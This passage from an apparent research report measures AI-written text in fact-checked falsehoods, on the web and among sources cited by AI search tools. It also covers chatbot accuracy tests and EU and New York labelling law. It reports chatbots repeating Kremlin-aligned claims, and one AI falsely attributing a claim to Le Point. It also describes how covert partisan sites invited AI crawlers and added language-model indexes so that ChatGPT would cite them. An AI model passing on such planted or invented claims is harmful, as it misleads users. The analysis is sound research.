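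Choosing suspicious claims can have the opposite effect and inflate the AI-generated share. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 false posts are AI-generated. If fact-checkers examine one in ten of the human-written posts but one in five of the AI-generated ones, because odd wording or a strange picture catches their attention, AI-generated posts will make up 18% of their cases instead of 10%. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

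These collections are also unsuitable for measuring how much false content there is, because the number of fact-checks depends mainly on how many people the organisations employ. According to *Monthly brief no. 53* (2025) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checkers, 32 European organisations published 1,722 fact-checks in October 2025. In June 2026, a group of the same size published 1,361. This does not show that the amount of false content fell by a fifth, and the number of fact-checks would not necessarily double if false content doubled.

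### Fact-checkers' figures for 2025 and 2026

MultiClaim's posts end in March 2024, and more recent figures mostly concern pictures. In an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, EDMO said it sends a monthly questionnaire to the 55 fact-checking organisations in its network, which cover the EU and Norway. Between 32 and 38 of them contributed to each count below. The counts include anything created or manipulated with AI.

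| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) reported that the December share was a record. The share reached 20% in January 2026, fell to about 17% in February, returned to 20% in March and was down to about 11% by May. EDMO's published series begins in March 2023, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT.

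Much of the change in AI's share of fact-checks follows the news. In March, 39% of fact-checks concerned the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026), and people circulated AI-generated scenes of missile strikes and surrendering soldiers. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of fact-checks about the war and 13% of the others involved AI, the war alone would have raised the overall share from 13% to almost 20%. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) describes a craze for AI-generated, often sexualised videos of football fans, which probably caused the June increase.

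EDMO's examples are nearly all images and videos. In September they included pictures of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front and a crowd of Indians supposedly arriving at Zagreb airport, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). EDMO does not report a separate share for text, so the difference between its 15% to 20% and the 1.85% in MultiClaim does not show a tenfold increase in AI-written falsehoods.

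British data also focuses on video and images. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 articles that the fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They include text in their definition of AI-generated content, but their format categories cover three kinds of video and one of still images, with none for written articles or posts.

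The 112 cases cannot be used to calculate the share of fact-checked falsehoods that involve AI, because the researchers selected them by searching Full Fact's website for mentions of AI. They also cannot support the report's opening statement that more people in the UK are exposed to more AI-generated misinformation than ever before, because the collection has no earlier period for comparison. The cases show how uncertain the AI label can be. Full Fact was certain that AI was used in only 33 cases and called it almost certain, or nearly so, in another 13. In the remaining 66, it considered AI use very likely, likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood. If fact-checking networks count these uncertain cases as AI, their AI shares will be somewhat too high.

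Written claims are even harder to classify. Fact-checkers focus on whether a claim is true, so they have little reason to investigate who wrote it. The low count of AI-written text in their records could mean that such text is rare or that nobody looked for it.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) used detectors on both text and images in X posts about the 2024 American election. It classified 12.33% of the images as AI-generated, nearly ten times the share for text. A tenth of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. The posts were not a collection of fact-checked falsehoods, and image and text detectors make different errors. Still, so large a gap suggests that fact-checkers see more AI images than AI text partly because AI images are more common on social media.

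The MultiClaim figures are still the best available for false text, and they imply that AI wrote at most a modest share of it in 2023. Even if the detectors produced no false positives and caught just one AI-generated post in five, well below their sensitivity in any of the five tests, AI would have written about 9% of that year's posts. The models have improved greatly since then and far more people use them, so the share today could be much higher. Running the same detectors on fact-checked posts from 2025 and 2026, with error rates measured on pre-2020 posts in each language, would show whether it is.

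## The share of all web pages that contain AI-written text

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained text written or revised by a language model, up from almost none before 2022. This share is a baseline for judging whether AI-written text is unusually common in news.

### Choosing the pages

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that scans the public web about once a month and publishes the results. Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 of its snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They used only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which make up about 58% of the pages in the archive. The sample leaves out most social media posts, along with pages that require a login or block Common Crawl's software.

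Because a simple random sample would include very few pages from the web's most prominent sites, Visokay and colleagues divided the sites in each snapshot into six groups by PageRank and sampled from every group. A site's PageRank is higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The highest-ranked group has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, so they used all of them. The two lowest-ranked groups contain 99% of all sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Most national news outlets are in the three groups in between.

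### Correcting for detector errors

Pangram's open model scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those with English text. Visokay and colleagues measured false positive rates on pages from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, where almost every flag must be a mistake. As a check, they ran Pangram's more accurate commercial model on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two.

The open model wrongly flagged as AI-written 7.9% of English-only pages from before 2022 on the most central sites, and 2.7% on the least central. Using a single false positive rate for the whole web would therefore have overstated the share of AI text on the most central sites and understated it on the least central.

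Visokay and colleagues estimated the detectors' sensitivity by running them on texts whose authorship was known. The open model detected 72% of the AI-generated texts in a large English collection but only 36% in a collection covering other languages.

They then corrected the flagged share separately for pages of each language type, length, web domain and level of centrality, and weighted each corrected share by the number of such pages on the web. The table shows these steps for an invented web with two kinds of site.

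| | Central sites | Small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 15% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| Corrected share | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| Share of all pages | 10% | 90% |

If the sampled pages were split evenly between the two kinds of site, the detector would flag 18.5% of them. After correction and weighting, the figure is about 26%.

The real model estimates all these quantities together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the range around the final figure. It also lets the error rates change once after 2021, because later pages contain text from newer language models.

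### Where AI text is most common

The share of web pages containing AI-written text rose by 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year until August 2026. By August 2026, the share differed widely between types of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Contain AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
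| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central groups of sites account for 78.8% of the rise since December 2021. They also hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the rise even if AI text had spread evenly. But the share of pages containing AI text rose faster there, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 on the other sites. Hanley and Durumeric found the same concentration among little-visited news sites.

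Visokay and colleagues estimate the overall share at 22.9% to 24.4%, but this narrow range depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed only once. Assuming the rates never changed raises the estimate to 27.7%, though that version of the model fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false positive rate change with every snapshot. The estimate for the end of the period then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely the rate could change, and AI text appeared to become less common towards the end. The pilot data could not show which version was right.

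The two detectors also provide only a limited check on each other. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram's open model flagged in the most recent snapshots, so the estimate depends mainly on Pangram.

Binoculars probably misses text from newer models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used it to identify whole websites dominated by AI text. The method worked well on sites the researchers had created in 2025 with Wix's AI tool, but it recognised none of the 67 more they created in September 2026, after Wix had overhauled the tool. In a related test, Pangram's commercial model correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014.

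### Existing pages and new ones

The 24% figure covers all pages in a snapshot, including many published before ChatGPT. The AI share is much higher among newly published pages.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, measures the AI-generated share of new articles. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026, and averaged the results. It counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text appeared to be. The AI-generated share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

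The AI-generated share of all web pages can keep rising after the share of new ones has levelled off. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages and 10% of them are AI-generated. Each year 200 pages chosen at random disappear and 200 new ones replace them, half of them AI-generated. The AI-generated share of new pages stays at 50%, but the share of all pages rises to 18% after one year, 24% after two and 30% after three.

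This explains why the two studies can find different trends, but not why AI's share of all pages began to rise faster. In the example, that share rises by less each year as it approaches 50%, because the size of the rise depends on the gap between AI's share of new pages and its share of existing ones. Based on Graphite's figures and the estimates for English-only pages from Visokay and colleagues, the gap averaged very roughly 25 percentage points both before and after January 2025. If the web replaced its pages at a steady rate, AI's share of English-only pages should have risen at about the same speed in both periods. Visokay and colleagues instead found that it rose by 6.7 points a year in the first period and 10.8 in the second.

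Some of the difference may arise because Graphite sampled only articles, so it would miss a later spread of AI text to product descriptions and business websites. Owners can also revise old pages with a language model, which adds to the number of pages containing AI text without any new article. The estimated speed of the increase also depends on the assumption about error rates that the pilot called into question.

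The levelling off that Graphite found could be an error if detectors were missing text from newer models. In their own data, He and Govindan suspect the same problem. Among sites that first appeared in the archive in late 2022, 2.0% were dominated by AI text. That share rose to 25.0% for sites that first appeared in early 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. They think the share may have fallen because website owners adopted models whose text Binoculars cannot recognise.

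The problem is less likely to explain Graphite's result. Graphite tested its detectors on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all recent models at the time, and each detector missed at most 5% of each model's articles. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited, which may be harder to recognise and may have become more common.

The number of AI-generated articles may still be growing if the total number of new articles is growing. But AI text is less common than some people expected. In 2022, the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

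### Other estimates from 2026

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of all the pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing, as did 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The 35% figure is lower than Graphite's 50% partly because it includes pages from as far back as late 2022, when AI text was still rare. Pew reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical of the rest.

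The 10% figure is less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages, although both studies used Pangram's open model. One reason is that Bestvater and colleagues included short pages and ran the detector on all of a page's text, which often includes menus and footers. They also chose a stricter threshold, at which the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and did not correct for the AI text it missed.

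Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they had included short pages and left in the menus. This whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure. The stricter threshold may account for the remaining difference.

Bestvater and colleagues also ran Pangram's commercial model on 62,370 of their pages and again found a consistent increase, though the model flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due entirely to a growing number of false positives from the open model.

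Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive to measure the flow of new pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled English-language pages that the archive had saved for the first time, with no more than one page from any site. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial model classified about 35% of the sampled pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The one-page limit means that a content farm with 10,000 articles counts no more than a site with a single page. This could explain why the figure is lower than Graphite's, but small sites also use more AI text, which should raise it.

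| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
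| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

### What the figures imply for news

None of these studies measures news separately, and most web pages are not news. Graphite's sample comes closest, but its articles include news, blog posts and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Many of the sites that He and Govindan classified as dominated by AI text belong to businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Others resemble content farms but don't cover news. One owner had 18 sites about recipes, homes and similar subjects, with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author.

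Newspapers seem to use much less AI text than other publishers of articles. In the summer of 2025, about half of new English articles on the web were AI-generated by Graphite's count, while the audit of American newspapers found that 9.1% of articles were AI-generated or mixed. The audit used Pangram, a detector with a low false positive rate on news, and Graphite used Pangram and two others. Because the audit's figure includes mixed articles, the real difference may be larger. Web-wide figures are therefore a poor guide to established newspapers. They may be a better guide to small, new sites, but nobody has separated the news sites from the rest of these samples. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their pages and detector scores, which researchers could match against lists of reliable and unreliable news sites.

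The 24% also includes pages that people wrote and then edited with a language model. In one test with essays and scientific texts, Pangram's models flagged at least a quarter of the documents that were less than 25% AI-written.

Visokay and colleagues, Bestvater and colleagues, and Graphite did not check whether any page was true. Dolezal and colleagues did, and found no significant link between a month's AI share and its share of false claims (p = 0.27), but their test was too small to rule one out. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, which gives at most seven or eight pages and fewer than 40 claims a month. If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% on AI-written pages were false, a rise in the AI share from zero to 35% would add less than one false claim a month to the sample, too few to distinguish from chance.

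The same study found that AI-written pages resembled each other more than human-written ones did and were about twice as positive in tone. This could mean that AI makes writing blander, or that businesses, which tend to write cheerfully about themselves, use AI more than others do.

Common Crawl cannot show whether people are publishing more, because the number of pages in a snapshot depends on how many the organisation collects. He and Govindan offer some evidence from sites that appeared in Bing's results for "how-to" searches in 2025 and had added pages every year from 2020 to 2022. They compared how quickly the Wayback Machine recorded new pages on each site before and after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose to 2.3 times its earlier level on the median site dominated by AI text and fell to 0.7 times on the median site that was not.

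This fits the prediction that publishers produce more when writing is cheaper, at least for those that rely heavily on AI. But as with DC Weekly, the publishers may have decided to expand before they adopted AI, and how-to sites may behave differently from news sites.

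## Whether readers and chatbots encounter AI-written news

AI-written sites have multiplied, but browsing data suggest that few people visit most of them. Their text could still reach people through chatbots and AI search tools that retrieve web pages and use them to write answers.

### Visits to unreliable sites

Researchers can measure exposure with browsing panels, whose members let software record the web pages they open. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* covers about 6 million visits by 1,069 American adults and found that the share of Americans who opened at least one unreliable site had continued to fall. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), citing a conference talk on the research, puts that share at 44% in 2016, 26% in 2020 and 16% in 2024.

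Moore and Dahlke (2023) found less exposure to unreliable sites in 2020 than in 2016, even though the list they used for 2020 was more than three times as long as the one used for 2016. An outdated list therefore does not explain this first drop, although it could produce a false decline by missing new sites.

People who opened unreliable sites in 2024 visited them more often than visitors did in 2020. If they averaged about 60% more visits each, the total number of visits did not fall. But the visits came from a smaller group, which fits the demand-limit argument that a few very interested people consume most misinformation.

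AI-generated unreliable sites reached more people in 2024 than in 2020, though they accounted for only a small fraction of all exposure to unreliable sites. Some increase was almost inevitable, since few such sites can have existed in 2020. The researchers could count visits only to AI-generated sites that had already been identified, so the true number was probably higher.

German data show little change over a similar period. *Little change in a changing landscape* (Oswald and Munzert, 2026) compared the browsing of 1,212 adults in 2017 with that of 436 in 2024. Unreliable news made up less than 1% of what they read, and this exposure was stable when the researchers matched similar people from the two years. The average quality of people's news fell slightly. The data come from desktop browsers, so they exclude reading in phone apps.

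These panels end in 2024, before most of the known AI content farms were found. France appears to be the only country with later audience figures for a large group of them. In France, the audience of the leading sites grew far more slowly than the number of known sites.

The French audience of 23 million people a month seems hard to reconcile with the German figure of below 1% because the two measure different things. Someone who opens one AI-generated article among 500 pages in a month counts as a visitor in the French data, even though that article is only 0.2% of their browsing. The French figures also include visits to harmless filler.

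### Stories that spread without visits

Traffic to thousands of little-read sites doesn't reliably show how many people see a particular false story, because a browsing panel records a visit when somebody opens an article but not when they read the same claim in a social media post. In the American research, Facebook's share of referrals to unreliable sites fell from 16% in 2016 to 3%, while X's role grew. People may have stopped seeing the claims on Facebook, or they may still see them there without clicking.

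NewsGuard counted 34 false claims in Storm-1516's campaigns against France and Germany, and they had about 8 million views each on X alone. An AI content farm that published 24 articles a day would need about 18 years to collect as many views as one of those claims if each article found 50 readers.

Language models had little to do with that reach, which depended on accounts and contacts that generated text does not provide. DC Weekly's story about Zelensky's yachts spread because people with large audiences repeated it. The operation behind the site also used media channels in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt, according to Wack and colleagues, and DC Weekly was its only outlet that posed as American.

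### How often AI search tools cite AI-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how many of the pages that AI search tools cite are AI-generated. They asked ChatGPT (with web search), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions in English, through the same websites ordinary users use. The questions about politics (175) and health (257) came from real conversations with AI search tools in the spring of 2025. The 280 questions about the environment came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

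The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, which classified 3,056 pages (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

| Tool | Pages cited per question | AI-generated share | AI-generated pages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 1.1 |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
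| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 0.7 |

ChatGPT has the lowest share of AI-generated pages among those it cites, but it cites twice as many pages as Gemini, so both cite about one AI-generated page per question. In the audit's figures, health has the highest AI-generated share of any subject, at 16.3%, ahead of the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.1%, but the audit's text describes the environment as highest.

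Most of the AI-generated pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia and an American government archive of medical papers, received 24% of all citations but supplied only about 3% of the AI-generated pages by the audit's count, or slightly more based on its figures for individual sites. Pangram flagged every cited page from iere.org (62 pages), biologyinsights.com (41), one section of a "sustainability directory" (37) and factually.co (28), a self-described "AI-powered research tool".

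Pangram also flagged 61 of 520 pages from Reddit, 35 of 78 from the Times of India and 15 of 1,180 from Wikipedia. News outlets were rare among the most cited sites, so the audit is mainly evidence about reference pages on health and the environment.

The 16% figure may be too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half human and half AI-generated, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This correction assumes that all 105 articles were AI-generated, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm.

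Neither figure is high for the web, since estimates for all English-language pages in the summer of 2026 range from 10% (Bestvater and colleagues) to 33% (Visokay and colleagues). AI search tools therefore do not seem to screen out AI-generated text, but there is no clear sign that they favour it. The audit did not check whether any of the flagged pages were false.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

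Tests of chatbots' accuracy usually start from known false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, almost double the rate a year earlier. Over that year, the chatbots began to search the web, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

Part of the rise came from the chatbots answering more questions. The earlier rate of false answers must have been roughly 18% of all questions, or 26% of those the chatbots answered. If their other answers were accurate, the share of all questions they answered accurately also rose, from about 51% to 65%. NewsGuard blames little-read websites, social media posts and AI content farms for the false answers, but the 35% figure combines these sources, so it doesn't measure how many of the false claims came from AI-written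 pages.

A more recent test had better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

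The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search results, even though NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but when Microsoft's Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to debunk the story. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

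NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, instead looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not.

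A chatbot can repeat a claim without endorsing it. In one answer, Claude attributed the Volnoye claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, whereas Mistral simply answered yes. The table converts GDI's percentages into shares of all 128 answers.

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim as true | 20% | 34% |
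| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |

The models' answers also varied. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the replies ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to an unqualified confirmation. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so different topics could have changed the result considerably.

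The NPR and GDI test results are consistent with each other. A chatbot that finds a fact-check can cite it, while one that finds only Russian state media has no other source to compare it with. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, lead author on the DC Weekly study, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The 70% figure applies to such gaps in coverage and is not a general error rate.

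It is also uncertain how much the Kremlin-aligned sites contributed. When GDI blocked 191 of them in a trial with Claude, they appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. But 13 answers agreed with the false claim with the block, and 10 without it. The trial was too small to rule out an effect, but Claude may have found the same claims on other sites.

GDI describes the sites as Kremlin-aligned, not as AI-written, and some of the sources that the models used, such as the news agency TASS, employed journalists long before ChatGPT. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a finding by the British think tank Demos that chatbots cite Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, but being under sanctions does not mean that an outlet's articles are AI-written.

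Citations don't always show where an answer came from. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, and NPR mentions research in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. The 16% in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos is a share of citations, so the share of information that comes from AI-generated pages could be higher or lower.

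### Imitation local news sites

Thin coverage is common in local politics too. In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about American election candidates, and 19 of the answers cited a network of sites made to look like local news, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon.

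The security firm VisionHeight found 37 sites in the network. Their operator, whom NPR could not identify, set them all up on 15 September, so they were about five weeks old when NPR ran its test. The sites invite AI companies' crawlers, present many articles as questions and answers, and include a plain-text index for language models, which most websites don't have.

NPR initially asked each question only once, but when it later repeated one question five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven questions. Google's search results and AI summaries did not show the sites either, although VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on the first page of results earlier that month. Whether such sites reach people therefore depends heavily on how each company ranks and filters its sources.

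VisionHeight suspects that the operator used AI because the articles appeared in large batches, but nobody has shown this. The articles were not necessarily false. Most of the sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as voting records, but they conceal who runs them. A person could write 16 short articles about one candidate in a few days, so the Beacon's success owed more to the lack of competing coverage than to the volume of text. AI would be more useful to an operator who wanted to do the same for hundreds of candidates at once.

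### The limits of demand

The browsing data support the argument that demand limits the effect of a larger supply, at least for direct reading. Readership has not grown in step with the number of sites. Similarly, flagged articles on Reddit drew fewer comments than other articles from the same sites.

Chatbots weaken the argument's assumption that most people who encounter misinformation were looking for it or at least receptive to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate's views on affordability has shown no interest in misinformation, but may receive material from a partisan site they would never have visited. A chatbot can also use the same page to answer everyone who asks a similar question.

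The importance of this route depends on how often people ask questions that only unreliable sites answer. Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million questions a day about current events. If one in 10,000 is a question of this kind, and the models behave as they did in GDI's test, they would state a false claim as true 200 to 340 times a day. If one in 100 is, they would do so 20,000 to 34,000 times a day. Only the companies that run the chatbots have the records needed to estimate the real proportion.

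Many people already see AI-written answers without choosing to. Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI summary. Fewer people used chatbots for political information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election, in which 9% had used a chatbot for this purpose in the previous four weeks, compared with 29% who had used a search engine. Both figures may be out of date because the technology has spread quickly.

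### Effects on belief

The British study also included an experiment in which participants researched two randomly chosen political topics, with two others as a comparison. Those who used a chatbot gained as much knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. This is good evidence that chatbots do not usually leave people worse informed than searching would, but the result may not hold for topics on which a chatbot finds mostly unreliable pages.

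Evidence on whether unreliable sites change people's beliefs is harder to interpret. Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, followed 1,194 American adults around the 2020 election. Those who visited unreliable sites were 17.3% more likely to believe the certified winner had not won. The sites may have persuaded some of them, but people who already doubted the result had more reason to visit. The data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI-written articles persuade people more or less than other articles do.

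No study appears to have traced a false claim from an AI-written page to a chatbot's answer and then to a reader's beliefs. The effect of caveats in chatbot answers is also unclear. When NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation, and many readers may not get that far.

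## Which remedies the evidence supports

A remedy for low-quality or misleading AI-generated news can target the company that supplies the model, the publisher of the article, the advertisers that fund it, or the search engine, social network or chatbot that distributes it. Governments have focused on publishers, requiring labels, while advertisers, Google and the AI companies mostly follow their own rules. Hardly anyone has measured what these remedies achieve, so the case for each still depends largely on how the parties it targets operate.

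### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires publishers to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July. The amendment kept the August date for publishers and only gave AI companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, and both duties now apply in full.

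In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. An AI-generated summary of a reporter's article about a town council needs a label, and so does a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares diets for people with a particular disease. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it does not need one. A chatbot that repeats claims from a labeled article in such a summary therefore does not have to include the label.

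Publishers do not have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system review the article is not enough. If anyone uses AI to change the substance after an editor has approved the text, the exemption lapses.

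In practice, readers can infer from the European label that nobody checked the article, which is more useful than knowing that software helped to write it. The label also gives newsrooms a reason to check, because a newspaper that properly reviews an article can publish it without the label. Such a review would have caught the outdated Fenerbahçe line-up. But outsiders cannot see whether a review took place. Established media may rely on their existing editorial processes to qualify for the exemption, and many of the American newspapers that published AI-generated articles with errors presumably had editors too.

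AI content farms clearly fall under the rule when they cover public affairs. The Commission gives the example of a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate human review, and says such text needs a label. The label must also be easy to notice when a reader first sees the article. The news site for Digne-les-Bains, which discloses in its legal notice that a program writes its articles, would probably not meet this requirement.

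To enforce the rule, an authority has to show that AI wrote or altered the text and that nobody reviewed it properly. It can show either without relying on a detector. For example, if a site publishes 500 articles in one day under one journalist's name, that journalist would have had less than three minutes for each, even working around the clock.

The fines may be too small to deter such sites. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. A one-person company with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €6,000 per fine, or about eleven days' turnover. Many of the known French operators are one-person companies, so authorities might have to fine them repeatedly to change their behaviour.

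A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, of which 219 had signed the section for organisations that publish AI-generated content. About a dozen of these are recognisable news publishers, nearly all Greek or Lithuanian, such as Dimokratia and Delfi. The low number is weak evidence of poor compliance, because a newspaper that reviews everything has little to label. But it means the code has not become a common standard for European news.

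### New York's bill and China's rules

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act on 5 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided on it by 1 October, when R Street Institute published *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026). She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and no decision seems to have been reported by early December.

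In November, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to the bill covering artistic and expressive content, which might have violated free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act covers only news media, but its definition of news media includes entertainment, and it regulates the press directly.

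The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". It exempts only content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright requires human authorship, so this exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the writing, whereas the European exemption depends on whether a person checked it.

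These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a reporter verifies every fact in an AI draft and changes nothing. The article needs no label in the EU if the newspaper takes responsibility for it, but it probably needs one in New York. If the reporter creatively rewrites and rearranges the draft without checking any facts, the article may avoid needing a label in New York but not in the EU. The European test is better suited to preventing errors. The New York bill also aims to protect journalists' jobs, which may explain why its test depends on authorship.

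The bill sets a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, but it does not define an offence. A site that publishes 24 unlabelled articles a day could owe about $3.6 million after a month if each article counts as an offence, or $1,000 if the whole site counts as one. A small newspaper that made an honest mistake about what "substantially" means would face the same uncertainty.

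The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) sets out the dispute over the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, supports it because newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI guidelines. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that it would force news organisations to carry the state's preferred message and let courts halt publication of unlabelled material. His second objection is more serious for accurate journalism, because the attorney general could use an injunction against an outlet that investigates the state government, even if the article contained no errors. Removing the injunction power and keeping the fines would reduce this danger, but would not answer his first objection, to compulsory labels.

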